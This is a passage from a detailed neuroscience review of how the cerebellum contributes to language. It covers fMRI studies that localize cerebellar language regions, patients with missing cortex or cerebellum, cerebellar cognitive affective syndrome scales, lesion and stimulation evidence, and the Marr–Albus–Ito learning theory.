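In *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, Casto, Poliak and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 15 years of scans that Fedorenko's laboratory had collected to study the neocortex. The scans also covered the cerebellum. The experiments had nearly 1,700 participants in total, counting people again for each additional experiment they took part in, as many did. More than 800 individuals took part, according to *A satellite language network in the brain* (MIT News).

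In the first experiments, researchers tested 754 people to find areas that respond to both written and spoken language. An area that responded only to written sentences might be processing print rather than language. Wolna and colleagues describe a listening version in which people hear passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and the same passages distorted until they are unintelligible.

Casto and colleagues found four regions, all in the right posterior cerebellum, that responded reliably to both written and spoken language. Irving and colleagues list their positions: the outer part of lobule VI; the back of lobule VI with parts of Crus I and Crus II; a region across Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb; and a region across lobules VIIb and VIIIa. These positions fit the wiring better than the pooled peaks in left lobule VI do.

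In a later study from the same group, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) gave the reading localizer to 74 adults. On their scale of signal strength, the response to sentences exceeded the response to nonwords by 0.24 on average in the language regions on the right, and by 0.08 in those on the left. They counted five regions on the right rather than four, because a search confined to the cerebellum found another in lobule IX.

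The second set of experiments, with 732 people, tested whether the four regions responded to anything besides language. In a social media thread about an early version of the paper, Casto (2025) lists the alternatives: movement and articulation, demanding mental tasks, music, social or communicative images, and other meaningful images. One of the demanding tasks tests spatial memory. People have to remember which squares lit up in a grid, eight in the hard version and four in the easy version.

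Only the region across Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb was language-selective, meaning that it responded to language but little or not at all to demanding tasks without language. The other three regions also responded to at least one non-language condition. The selective region is the best answer so far to the problem with Petersen's task, because a region that helped with effort in general should also have responded when people did arithmetic or memorised squares.

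Whether a region counts as selective for language depends on the tasks used for comparison. Wolna and colleagues compared language only with spatial memory, and found that the region across lobules VIIb and VIIIa was selective too. So were the hippocampus and the amygdala, which are better known for their roles in memory and emotion. In Casto and colleagues' wider set of tests, the region across Crus I, Crus II and VIIb remained selective, but the one across VIIb and VIIIa did not. Some untested activity might still engage the region that remained selective, but the obvious candidates did not.

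### How similar is the selective region to the language cortex?

Casto and colleagues' remaining experiments compared the selective region with the language areas of the neocortex. In 100 people, the selective region was active both when they understood language and when they produced it. The neocortical language areas also respond in both cases. An area that only recognised incoming words, or only prepared speech, would have responded in just one.

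In an experiment with ten people, the region responded to sentences whether or not they were about social matters. This comparison matters because the nearby middle parts of Crus I and Crus II respond strongly when people reason about others' beliefs, and many ordinary sentences are about people.

In another experiment, with 85 people, activity in all four regions rose and fell with activity in the neocortical language areas. The correlation was strongest for the selective region.

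The evidence on difficulty is more limited because it comes from five people. Casto and colleagues report that the selective region responded more to harder sentences, as the language cortex does. Accounts of the experiment differ on one kind of difficulty, surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given the words before it. In 2025 Casto wrote that surprisal did not strongly affect the region, but The Transmitter's *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas*, a news report on the published paper, reports that both the cerebellar and cortical areas responded more to surprising sentences. Some theorists think the cerebellum predicts upcoming words, so the effect of surprisal would be worth testing again in a larger group.

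The cerebellar region also differed clearly from the neocortex. The Transmitter reports that the region and the language cortex both responded strongly to meaningful sentences, but the cerebellar region responded more weakly than the language cortex to grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which keeps the grammar of a sentence but replaces its content words with invented ones. The abstract of the preprint, also called *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, adds that the region was less sensitive than the neocortex to the meanings of individual words. It seems to respond mainly to the meaning of whole sentences.

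The researchers' emphasis shifted over time. In a conference abstract, Casto, Lipkin and colleagues (2025) wrote that the region did not support finding words or building phrases. In the preprint, they wrote more cautiously that it was less sensitive to these processes, and in the published abstract they stress how closely it mirrors the language cortex. These descriptions are compatible, because two areas can respond to the same broad range of language but differ in which parts they respond to most strongly. But "mirrors" alone makes the resemblance sound closer than the results with nonsense sentences suggest.

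All of these experiments come from one laboratory, and Wolna and colleagues' study is not an independent check, since it involved several of the same researchers and used a similar collection of scans. The location of the language responses has better independent support. King and colleagues used a battery of tasks and found language responses near the border of Crus I and Crus II, and Xue and colleagues found a language network in the cerebellum from resting activity alone.

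### The three mixed regions

Casto and colleagues suggest that the three regions with mixed responses combine information from different parts of the neocortex. During a conversation, a person may have to understand a sentence, look at what the speaker is pointing to and plan a movement. These functions rely on largely separate areas of the neocortex, so the brain has to combine signals from those areas somewhere.

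Mixed responses seem to be unusual outside the cerebellum. Wolna and colleagues searched the whole brain for areas that respond to both written and spoken language and found 22. Only two of these also responded strongly to the spatial memory task, and both were in the cerebellum.

Another possible explanation is that the scanner blurs neighbouring areas together. Wolna and colleagues acknowledge that sharper scans might reveal separate groups of neurons. Blurring is a particular problem in the cerebellum. Most of the laboratory's scans used voxels of about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres, each of which would hold around 8 million neurons at the cerebellum's average density. Sereno and colleagues lost half of the cerebellar surface when they reduced their scan's resolution to half a millimetre, so a much larger functional voxel probably covers several folds. One fold could respond to sentences and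 the next to finger movements, and the scan would show a single region that responds to both.

Integration also fits poorly with the monkey tracing experiments, in which the loops through the motor and prefrontal cortex stayed largely separate. Integration remains possible, but the mixed responses are weak evidence for it until someone scans these regions at a much finer scale.

### Sound, grammar or meaning?

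The localizer compares two kinds of material, so it shows where the brain responds to language but little about which features of language matter. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* (2021), LeBel, Jain and Huth instead scanned five people, including themselves, as they listened to more than five hours of autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

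The researchers described the stories in five ways, from raw sound to meaning in context. For each description, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each voxel's activity from the story's features two to eight seconds earlier, because blood flow lags behind neural activity. They then tested the models on a ten-minute story not used in the fitting. If a model predicts a voxel's response to a new story, the voxel's activity must be related to something in the description that the model uses.

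| Description of the story | Features | Voxels predicted in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Strength of 256 frequency bands | None |
| Articulation | 22 positions and movements of the mouth | A few, near the middle of the posterior cerebellum |
| Part of speech | 17 classes, such as noun and verb | Many, best in Crus I and Crus II |
| Word meaning | 985 numbers based on which words occur together | Many, in Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIII |
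| Meaning in context | 768 numbers from the language model GPT | Most of the posterior cerebellum |

For the last description, LeBel and colleagues used an early version of GPT, an artificial neural network that learns to predict the next word. They gave it each word with the 25 words before it and recorded the activity of one of its middle layers. The resulting numbers depend on the word's context, so "bank" would get different numbers in a story about fishing than in one about a robbery.

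The sound features predicted activity in the auditory cortex well but did not significantly predict any voxel in the cerebellum. The context features predicted best in both structures. However, the five descriptions overlap, because when the speaker pauses, for example, all of them change at once. LeBel and colleagues therefore worked out how much each description added to the other four:

unique contribution of context = variation explained by all five descriptions − variation explained by the four without context

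In the cerebellum, only the context features made a unique contribution significantly above zero. This supports the conclusion that the cerebellum responds mainly to the meaning of language. It does not rule out some response to sound or grammar, since most of the variation that the models explained could be attributed to more than one type of feature. The result also does not show that the cerebellum works like GPT, because the features only have to carry information related to the cerebellum's activity.

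LeBel and colleagues also sorted voxels into five groups by the kinds of words each voxel responded to most. Both the cerebellum and the neocortex contained all five groups, but the cerebellum had a larger share of voxels in the group for words about people and social life, and smaller shares in the groups for words about mental states, concrete things and places.

LeBel and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum is involved in cognition generally rather than in language as such. Casto and colleagues, however, found a region that responds to language and to nothing else they tested. The two studies measured different things, so these findings need not conflict. A story makes listeners picture places, follow arguments and wonder what people are thinking. A model based on meaning will pick up all of that activity and, as Irving and colleagues note, will not separate it from understanding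 language. LeBel and colleagues also described the whole cerebellum, most of which is not language-selective, while Casto and colleagues identified a small region that is.

Both results could therefore be right, with much of the posterior cerebellum responding to what a story is about and a small part of it responding specifically to language. The two studies, done in different laboratories with different methods, also found that the cerebellum responds more to meaning across several words than to sounds or single words.

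### The right cerebellum and the left cortex

A few people have their language areas in the right half of the neocortex instead of the left. If the cerebellum's role in language depends on its connections with the opposite half of the neocortex, these people should have language on the left side of the cerebellum. *Crossed cerebro-cerebellar language dominance* (2005) tested this in 14 healthy people as they thought of words beginning with a given letter. Language was dominant in the left half of the neocortex in seven of them and in the right half in the other seven. The dominant half of the cerebellum was opposite the dominant half of the neocortex.

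The usual explanation is that the cerebellum gets its functions from the cerebral cortex. On this view, all patches of the cerebellum are much alike at birth, and one comes to respond to language because the language cortex sends it signals. The uniform structure of the cerebellar cortex makes this plausible. But researchers cannot properly test it in ordinary brains, because the functions of the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex would also match if the cerebellum shaped the cortex or if the two developed in parallel.

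Wang and colleagues studied two people who lack the normal source of those signals. EG is a right-handed woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe, probably because of a cyst that formed before or around birth. C1 is a girl, 14 at the time of the scan, who was born without the left half of her neocortex because an artery was blocked in the womb. Both have normal language and cognition, with their language areas in the right half of the neocortex. If the cerebellum gets its functions from the opposite half of the cortex, the right half of the cerebellum should not respond to language in either of them.

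EG did the reading localizer and the spatial memory task. Wang and colleagues compared the two halves of her cerebellum with an index:

lateralisation = (left − right) / (left + right)

Here "left" and "right" stand for how much more strongly each half of the cerebellum responded, on average, to sentences than to nonwords. The 74 comparison adults averaged −0.12, so about 56 per cent of the response was on the right. EG scored 0.28, with 64 per cent on the left, and was more left-sided than all but one of the comparison group. Activity in her left cerebellum closely mirrored the usual pattern on the right, and the same region across Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb was the most selective.

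This part of the result fits inheritance well, since the main language areas of EG's cerebellum had moved to the side opposite her language cortex. The response in her right cerebellum challenges it. That response was weak, averaging 0.04, but it did not differ significantly from the 0.08 that ordinary people show on their weaker side. One of the four regions there, across lobules VIIb and VIIIa, was strongly selective for language. Its selectivity score, the response to language minus the response to the memory task, was 0.42, compared with 0.09 for the roughly matching region on her left.

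The selective region is the most striking of four regions in one person, and its selectivity was within the normal range for the weaker side. EG also still has part of her left cortex. Wang and colleagues found no sign that this tissue responds to language, but it could have sent simpler information about speech sounds to the right cerebellum.

C1 has no left neocortex that could do so. While she listened to short spoken stories, several regions of her right cerebellum responded, including the one across Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb. The pattern closely matched that of the typical right cerebellum, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between EG's right cerebellum and the typical pattern for the weaker side was 0.28.

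However, C1 did a different task. Wang and colleagues compared her response to stories with her response to no stimulus, so the difference includes hearing, attention and memory as well as language. They did not analyse a non-language task for her, so they cannot tell from her data whether any region was selective for language. It is also unclear why the person missing more of her cortex had the more typical cerebellum. Wang and colleagues suggest that abnormal signals from EG's remaining left cortex may have been more disruptive than no signals, but the difference in tasks could also explain it.

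### Does the cerebellum develop language areas by itself?

If the right cerebellum did not get its language responses from the left cortex, the most likely source is the right cortex, which was intact in both people and contained their language areas. Most fibres between the neocortex and the cerebellum cross the midline, but some connect regions on the same side.

Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the two halves of EG's cerebellum were arranged differently and should have matched if the same cortex had organised both. That argument is not very strong. The language regions in the two halves of the cerebellum are not mirror images in ordinary people either. The crossed and uncrossed fibres might come from somewhat different parts of the cortex, and in a child who lacks the left cortex, uncrossed fibres might take over connections that crossed ones normally make.

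Signals could also have passed from the left cerebellum to the right, but the two halves have very few direct connections. Wang and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the cerebellum partly organises itself. Experiments in cats show that the cerebellum receives signals about sound directly from the ear and brainstem, even without the neocortex, and a child's cerebellum could use such signals to organise itself. Brain scans of newborns also show organised networks in the cerebellum before its long connections with the neocortex have fully developed.

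The two cases count against the strict version of inheritance, in which each half of the cerebellum needs language signals from the opposite half of the cortex. But none of this evidence shows that the human cerebellum can develop language areas without any neocortex. A looser version, in which the neocortex shapes the cerebellum through whatever connections are available, is still consistent with both cases and also explains why EG's main language areas were on the left. We can't tell whether that version or self-organisation is right from two people of different ages who did different tasks. Scanning the same children as they learn to talk would be a better test.

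### What the scans cannot settle

The selective region might respond to language only because the language cortex sends it signals, since fMRI mostly measures the cerebellum's input. Jörn Diedrichsen, a neuroscientist at Western University, raised this possibility when he discussed Casto and colleagues' results with The Transmitter. Casto wrote that the region plausibly inherits sentence meanings from the language cortex. The weaker response to nonsense sentences shows that the region doesn't exactly copy the cortex's activity, but this could be because the cortex sends only some of its signals or because the pons filters them on the way.

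The scans also do not show what the region does with its input. MIT News reports that the researchers doubt it does the same job as the language cortex, because its neurons are organised so differently. The region might be selective for language only because most of its signals come from language areas, while its circuit performs the same general-purpose computation that the circuit in lobule V performs on signals about the hand. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, consider it firmly established that the cerebellum is important in cognition, but write that exactly what it contributes is still unknown.

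Finally, a scan cannot show whether people need the region to understand sentences. The same area would be active whether losing it would have no effect on their understanding, slow it a little, or leave them hardly able to understand at all. To find out which, researchers have to study people whose cerebellum is damaged or missing.

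## What happens to language and reasoning when the cerebellum is damaged or missing?

Studies of brain damage can test whether a task needs a particular region. They have done this for grip strength, which patients with cerebellar damage largely keep. If people lost the region spanning Crus I, Crus II and lobule VIIb but still understood sentences as quickly and as well as before, that would indicate that the healthy brain does not need it to understand sentences.

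Poor performance on cognitive tests after cerebellar damage is hard to interpret. The damage slurs speech and slows the hands, and most tests of thinking require people to speak, draw or press keys, often against the clock, so a low score may reflect a motor problem. Strokes and tumours are also rarely confined to one region, and even a lesion confined to the cerebellum can disrupt distant parts of the brain that relied on its signals.

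### Twenty patients in Boston

*The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome* (Schmahmann and Sherman, 1998) describes 20 people who came to Massachusetts General Hospital over seven years. Thirteen had had a stroke, three had an inflamed cerebellum after an infection, three had a slowly shrinking cerebellar cortex, and one had just had surgery for a tumour. Schmahmann and Sherman did not choose them for having cognitive problems, and they left out people with a history of psychiatric illness or of alcohol or drug abuse, or with damage elsewhere in the brain.

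Most of the patients shared a pattern of problems, which Schmahmann and Sherman named the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. It has four groups of signs:

- **Executive:** Eighteen patients had trouble with planning, switching between tasks or holding things in mind. Of the 16 whose working memory the doctors tested, 11 did poorly.
- **Spatial:** Nineteen drew or copied diagrams in a disorganised way.
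- **Language:** Eighteen came up with few words when asked to list, say, animals. Thirteen had trouble naming things, eight spoke in an odd tone of voice, often high and childish, and six spoke ungrammatically.
- **Emotional:** Fifteen had become either flat and indifferent or impulsive and over-familiar.

The severity of the symptoms varied widely. A college student spoke in baby talk, undressed in the corridor and hid under the bedclothes after surgeons removed a tumour from the middle of her cerebellum. When the doctors asked her how a dog and a cat were alike, she answered that a dog is brown. A communications director who had a small stroke on the right side of her cerebellum went to work the same day, but she noticed that she could no longer keep several things in mind at once and had trouble following the classic novels she loved.

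Many of the patients also took standard psychological tests. The table gives their average scores in standard deviations from the norm for healthy people. About one healthy person in six scores below −1, and about one in 44 below −2.

| Test (Schmahmann and Sherman) | Average score | Patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a complex figure | −5.9 | 13 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | −2.7 | 16 |
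| Listing animals | −1.5 | 10 |
| Naming pictures | −1.4 | 13 |
| Overall IQ | −1.0 | 13 |
| Repeating digits backwards | −0.6 | 15 |
| Retelling a story just heard | −0.4 | 14 |
| Explaining what words mean | −0.1 | 10 |

The patients' average IQ was about 85, although they averaged nearly two years of education beyond high school. But they did worst at copying a figure, which takes a steady hand, and at listing words quickly, which takes fast speech. They could explain what words meant about as well as other people. None had a standard form of aphasia, the loss of language that often follows damage to the left side of the cortex.

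Patients with damage to the posterior lobe, which contains Crus I and Crus II, had the clearest cognitive problems. Those with damage only to the anterior lobe, which is mainly involved in movement, had slight ones. Brain imaging would predict this pattern, and slurred speech alone would not produce it.

The study has weaknesses. It compared patients with published norms instead of a matched control group, and nobody knew how most of them would have scored before they fell ill. The selection was also less strict than it sounds, since one patient had patchy changes at the back of his cortex as well as a large cerebellar stroke.

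A deeper problem is that damage to the cerebellum can reduce activity in distant parts of the brain, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. A week after a salesman had a stroke in his right cerebellum, a scan showed patches of reduced blood flow in both halves of his cortex, more on the left. In *The enigmatic linguistic cerebellum*, Mariën and Beaton (2014) describe diaschisis as a likely cause of language problems after cerebellar damage, because the cortex loses signals that normally excite it. If so, the cerebellum would still matter to language, but the lost ability might be one that the cortex carries out, and the cortex would be working badly for lack of input.

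Four patients with sudden damage took the tests again one to nine months later. Most of their scores had returned to the normal range, though executive function was still about one standard deviation below average. A patient with a slowly shrinking cerebellum got worse over three years.

### A ten-item test for the bedside

Full psychological testing takes hours, so Hoche, Guell and colleagues devised a short version in *The cerebellar cognitive affective/Schmahmann syndrome scale* (2018). They gave a large set of tests to 77 patients and to healthy people, and kept ten items that distinguished the groups. These include listing words, repeating digits, drawing a cube and recalling words after a delay. A patient possibly has the syndrome if they fail one item, probably has it if they fail two, and definitely has it if they fail three or more.

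A test's sensitivity is the share of affected people it identifies, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it correctly clears. Hoche and colleagues tried the scale on 39 new patients and 55 healthy people, and the results looked good. But they tested whether the scale could distinguish cerebellar patients from healthy people, while a doctor who already knows that a patient's cerebellum is affected wants to know whether the patient's thinking is impaired.

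Reumers, Maas and colleagues (2025) ran the more relevant comparison in *Validation of the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome (CCAS) scale in CCAS patients*. They gave 79 cerebellar patients about an hour of standard tests, which showed impairment in 49 but not in the other 30, and then checked whether the short scale agreed with those results.

| Items failed | Hoche and colleagues: patients against healthy people | Reumers and colleagues: impaired against unimpaired patients |
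|---|---|---|
| One or more ("possible") | sensitivity 95%, specificity 78% | sensitivity 98%, specificity 10% |
| Two or more ("probable") | sensitivity 82%, specificity 93% | sensitivity 88%, specificity 43% |
| Three or more ("definite") | sensitivity 46%, specificity 100% | sensitivity 65%, specificity 67% |

Of the 30 patients who were unimpaired on the longer tests, 27 failed at least one item on the shorter test, and ten were classed as "definitely" having a syndrome.

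The scale also flags many healthy people. Thieme, Rubarth and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing selectivity of the Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome Scale*, gave the German version to 209 patients and 232 healthy people, and the original rule flagged 67 per cent of the healthy group. Older people and people with less schooling score lower whether or not their cerebellum is damaged. When Thieme and colleagues corrected the total score for age, education and sex, the false positive rate fell to 13 per cent, but the scale then detected only 48 per cent of the patients. For the Hungarian version, Szabó-Műhelyi, Bencsik and Hegedűs raised the three cut-offs to five, six and seven, but specificity was still only 74 per cent at the highest cut-off.

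These results make it hard to trust claims about how common the syndrome is. For instance, *Cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome after acute cerebellar stroke* reports that 21 of 25 patients met the original cut-offs for a definite diagnosis, but the true share could be much lower.

### How much of it is slurred speech?

In Thieme and colleagues' study, the word-listing items best separated patients from healthy people. They are also the items whose scores slurred speech is most likely to distort. Someone who needs twice as long to say "elephant" will list fewer animals in a minute, however quickly the words come to mind.

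Reumers and colleagues measured how often slow speech leads to a false diagnosis of cognitive impairment. They had patients repeat the syllables "pa-ta" as fast as possible for ten seconds, and 18 were abnormally slow. All 18 counted as cognitively impaired. After the researchers adjusted the patients' scores on two timed speaking tests for their speed of speech, 12 of the 18 still counted as impaired. The other six had been misdiagnosed because they spoke slowly.

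Other evidence also suggests that slurred speech doesn't fully explain these patients' language problems. Schmahmann and Sherman noticed that some patients with a recent injury and almost clear speech listed fewer words than others who had slurred badly for years. Mariën and Beaton describe one stroke patient with damage in right lobules I to VI who slurred, and another with damage in right lobules VII to IX who spoke clearly but did badly at naming pictures. These are only two patients, but slurring is hard to use as an explanation for the second one's difficulty. Mariën and Beaton also report that patients tend to have more trouble listing words by first letter than by category, although both tasks take about the same effort to pronounce.

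*The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (Ahmadian, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2019) combined ten studies to compare 212 adults whose brain damage was limited to the cerebellum with 209 healthy people. The patients were significantly worse at listing words, arranging blocks to match a pattern, remembering pictures, and the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The only evidence of a language deficit came from listing words, which also depends on executive skills. The patients were not significantly worse on a test for aphasia.

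Ahmadian and colleagues interpret "effect scores" of 2.06 to 4.05 as a sign of large deficits. But these are more likely Z statistics, which measure how confident one can be that a difference exists and are a poor guide to its size. If they were differences in standard deviations, the scores of patients and healthy people would hardly overlap, yet in Reumers and colleagues' study many people without cognitive impairment also failed a word-listing item.

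Some careful studies have found no effect on language in patients with cerebellar damage. Mariën and Beaton mention the German neurologist Dagmar Timmann, whose group has reported such negative results and warned about the limits of lesion studies. Timmann is also the senior researcher on the German study of the scale, so she evidently takes the cognitive symptoms seriously but doubts how far they extend to language.

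### Subtraction, shifted letters and an invented grammar

A better way to deal with slowness is to compare two conditions that need nearly the same movement and see whether patients slow down more in one of them. Daniel, Vakil and Saban (2025) did this in three experiments, reported in *High cognitive violation of expectations is compromised in cerebellar ataxia*. All of the patients had SCA6, an inherited disease that mainly affects the cerebellum. They had mild to moderate movement problems and took part online, on their own computers.

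In the first experiment, 15 patients and 15 healthy people judged whether subtractions such as 9 − 5 − 1 = 4 were right. People usually take longer to reject a wrong answer than to accept a right one. This delay was 238 milliseconds in the healthy group and 160 milliseconds longer in the patients. Daniel and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a second subtraction. It slowed the healthy group by 831 milliseconds and the patients by 79 milliseconds more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

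The second experiment, with 26 people in each group, used letters. Given "C M" and the rule "+1", the right answer is "D N". Wrong answers again slowed the patients more than the healthy group, this time by 372 milliseconds. Adding a second letter did not slow the patients significantly more than the healthy group.

General slowness would not produce these results. If patients did everything a fifth more slowly, the effect of the extra step should have grown the most, because it was the largest. Instead, in the subtraction task, it grew by about a tenth, while the smaller effect grew by about two thirds. Daniel and colleagues conclude that the cerebellum helps people handle violated expectations, as when they work out an answer and then see a different one on the screen.

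Other explanations are possible. According to the preprint version by Daniel and colleagues (2025), people in the subtraction task pressed one key for right answers and another for wrong ones, so the two conditions differed a little in movement. Patients might also have been more cautious and rechecked the subtraction before rejecting an answer. Daniel and colleagues did not have brain scans for many of the patients, so they could not link the results to any particular part of the cerebellum.

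The third experiment came closest to language and depended less on speed. Twenty patients and 20 healthy people typed strings of letters that followed the hidden rules of a miniature grammar, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. The patients were clearly worse at this when the new strings contained less familiar combinations of letters. The groups did not differ when the combinations were more familiar, but Daniel and colleagues say this condition may have been too hard for everyone. Average accuracy over the whole task was only 57 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

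The patients could do all of this, getting 88 per cent of the subtractions right, against 91 per cent for the healthy group, and 76 per cent of the letter problems, against 75. Their main deficit was a delay of a fraction of a second when an answer was wrong. Arithmetic and letter puzzles also differ from ordinary conversation, and Daniel and colleagues note that studies of word meaning and working memory in cerebellar patients have had mixed results.

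### Children who stop talking after surgery

Loss of speech from cerebellar damage is most severe in children. Tumours near the cerebellum are among the more common childhood brain tumours, and some children stop speaking soon after surgeons remove one, a condition called cerebellar mutism. Ahmadian and colleagues describe it as a complete or nearly complete loss of speech, with rapid mood swings and changes in behaviour, and regard it as the more severe counterpart of the adult syndrome.

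Robertson and colleagues reported in 2006 that cerebellar mutism, a loss of speech after surgery, affected about a quarter of 450 children who had an operation for medulloblastoma, a malignant tumour of the cerebellum. Speech usually returns within weeks or months, though it is slurred at first. Recovery is often incomplete, and most of the severely affected children in that study still had language problems a year later.

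Mutism after cerebellar surgery doesn't prove that language needs the cerebellum, because a child who cannot speak has not necessarily lost language. The child may have trouble starting or planning speech. Schmahmann and Sherman review work reporting that these children also initiate other voluntary movements poorly, which suggests a wider difficulty with starting to act. Diaschisis, reduced function in brain areas connected to the damaged one, probably contributes as well. Ahmadian and colleagues cite blood-flow scans that showed reduced activity in non-motor parts of the cortex in affected children. The usual explanation is that surgery damaged the pathway carrying signals out of the cerebellum.

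Cerebellar damage may harm language more when it comes early in life, but the effect of age is hard to separate from the type of damage and its treatment. Mutism is much better known in children than in adults, and Schmahmann and Sherman note that children with cerebellar lesions had more severe language problems than adults. But the children mostly had tumours in the middle of the cerebellum, while the adults mostly had strokes to one side. Many of the children also had radiotherapy and chemotherapy, which can harm thinking by themselves.

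There is a good biological reason to expect early damage to the cerebellum to be worse for language than later damage, but the evidence in humans is indirect. In *Cerebellar development after preterm birth*, Iskusnykh and Chizhikov (2022) explain that Purkinje cells release a protein that keeps the precursors of granule cells dividing. Early harm to Purkinje cells can therefore leave the whole cerebellum short of granule cells. Much of this growth happens in the last three months of pregnancy, so babies born early are at particular risk. Between 25 and 50 per cent of preterm babies later have problems with thinking, behaviour, language or movement, and many have an unusually small cerebellum. However, they also have more brain bleeds, infections and side effects of treatment, any of which could harm the cortex too, so these problems may not come from the cerebellum.

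### Growing up without a cerebellum

In rare cases the cerebellum hardly develops. The best-known example is a 24-year-old Chinese woman whom Yu and colleagues described in *Brain* in 2015. She went to hospital with dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She was married and had a daughter.

Her history does not support the idea, inspired by cases like hers, that people can be perfectly normal without a cerebellum. News stories emphasized that no one had noticed for 24 years that hers was missing, but she could not walk unaided until she was seven, and her speech was not intelligible until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly. Her doctors judged her mental impairment to be mild and her movement problems moderate.

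The idea is much older than her case. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein reviewed earlier reports of people born without a cerebellum and found no good evidence that any of them had moved normally. Fiez and Stoodley agree in their review, though the impairments varied greatly in severity.

Even so, the woman understood what people said to her and could answer. A brain can therefore learn a language without a cerebellum, though slowly and imperfectly, whatever the cerebellum normally does for language. Her case is much stronger evidence of this than cases of partial damage, because those patients may be using the cerebellar tissue they still have.

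The cerebellum may still contribute to language in other people, because when a brain develops without one, other regions can take on its functions from the start. Similarly, EG and C1 have normal language without an intact left cortex, even though the left cortex is important for language in most people. However, they had a healthy right cortex that could take over. Someone with no cerebellum has no second cerebellum to do the same, which may be why the outcome is worse.

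### Stimulating the healthy cerebellum

Stimulating the brain through the skull avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can compare the same healthy brain with and without it. Magnetic pulses can briefly disrupt the tissue under a coil, and a weak electric current between two electrodes can make neurons slightly more or less likely to fire.

*The cerebellum and cognitive neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum made eight healthy people worse at a spatial task with numbers. The most informative experiment on language is by Lesage and colleagues (2012). People listened to sentences such as "The man will sail the boat" while looking at pictures, only one of which showed something that can be sailed. Listeners normally look at the boat before they hear the word "boat". After magnetic stimulation of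 the right cerebellum, they were slower to do this, but not when the verb gave no clue. A general effect on eye movements should have slowed them in both cases.

Results with electric current have been less reliable. In 2012 Pope and Miall reported that a current meant to reduce activity in the right cerebellum made people faster at thinking of verbs for nouns, the task Petersen and colleagues had used in the 1980s. Spielmann and colleagues repeated the verb experiment in 2017 and found no effect. The current spreads widely through the head, and it is hard to know how much reaches deeply folded tissue such as Crus II, so we can learn little from a null result about whether the cerebellum matters. The surprising improvement reported in 2012 is also weak evidence that it does, because it was not replicated.

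### Next to damage in the cortex

People with cerebellar damage struggle with many of the same kinds of test as people with strokes elsewhere in the brain. *Cognitive impairment after a stroke in young adults*, a meta-analysis, found medium-sized deficits in language, working memory and executive function more than six months after a stroke, and large ones in processing speed. Ahmadian and colleagues found deficits in word-listing, executive function and processing speed after cerebellar damage. *A Comparative Study on Cognitive Assessment in Cerebellar and Supratentorial Stroke* also reports that problems with attention and executive function after cerebellar strokes resemble those after frontal-lobe strokes.

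But such comparisons are a poor guide to what each structure contributes, because they include many small strokes, and a stroke that misses the language areas may leave language intact. A fairer comparison is between people who have lost most of the tissue that responds to language. When a large stroke destroys the language areas of an adult's left cortex, it usually causes severe aphasia. People may be unable to find everyday words or follow a simple request, and many never fully recover.

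The lawyer in Schmahmann and Sherman's study comes about as close as possible to the same experiment in the cerebellum. His stroke damaged almost the whole right half, the side that responds most to language, and the lower and outer parts of the left. Two weeks later his speech was badly slurred, he swore at the examiner and he had trouble with abstract reasoning, but he could understand, repeat and read normally. Nine months later he still had mild problems with spatial tasks and was somewhat disinhibited, and he may well have been sharper before the stroke. But his verbal IQ was above average, even though he had probably lost more than half of his cerebellum, and with it perhaps twice as many neurons as there are in the entire cortex.

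## What does the cerebellum compute, and could it do the same for words as for movements?

People can lose much of the cerebellum and keep most of their language, so any contribution it makes to understanding sentences is probably helpful rather than essential. To work out what it might contribute, theorists have started from its unusually regular circuit, in which the same arrangement of granule cells, parallel fibres and Purkinje cells repeats across the whole cerebellar cortex. In 1969 the theorist David Marr proposed what this arrangement could do. The engineer James Albus published a similar theory in 1971, and the physiologist Masao Ito later found experimental support for its central claim. The theory is now named after all three.

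### How the circuit could learn

In the Marr–Albus–Ito theory, the cerebellar cortex learns to produce the right output for each pattern of input. Mossy fibres bring in the pattern, for example the position of the arm and a copy of the command the motor cortex just sent. A granule cell fires only if enough of its few inputs are active at once, so its signal represents a combination, such as "elbow bent and arm moving fast". A Purkinje cell adds up the signals of a great many granule cells, giving more weight to those with stronger synapses. If the output is wrong, a climbing fibre fires, and the synapses that were active just beforehand change in strength.

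In symbols:

y = w · g(Ax)

Here x is the list of mossy-fibre activities. A is a table of the wiring, with one row for each granule cell, and almost all of its entries are zero because each cell receives so few inputs. The threshold, g, turns each granule cell's total into a 1 if the total is high enough and a 0 if it is not. The list w holds the strengths, or weights, of the synapses onto the Purkinje cell. The dot means that each granule cell's signal is multiplied by its weight and the products are added up. In the classic theory A stays fixed, and only w changes:

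change in w = learning rate × (wanted output − y) × g(Ax)

A weight can change only if its granule cell was firing, because otherwise the last term is zero.

Marr thought the climbing fibre strengthened the active synapses, while Albus thought it weakened them. Experiments by Ito and colleagues in the early 1980s favoured Albus. Weakening a synapse can raise the cerebellum's output, because Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei. For simplicity, y stands for that output here, so raising a weight in the formula corresponds to weakening a synapse.

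### Why spread the signals out first?

If a Purkinje cell received input directly from the mossy fibres, without granule cells, it would compute a weighted sum of their signals, and no set of weights can separate certain overlapping patterns.

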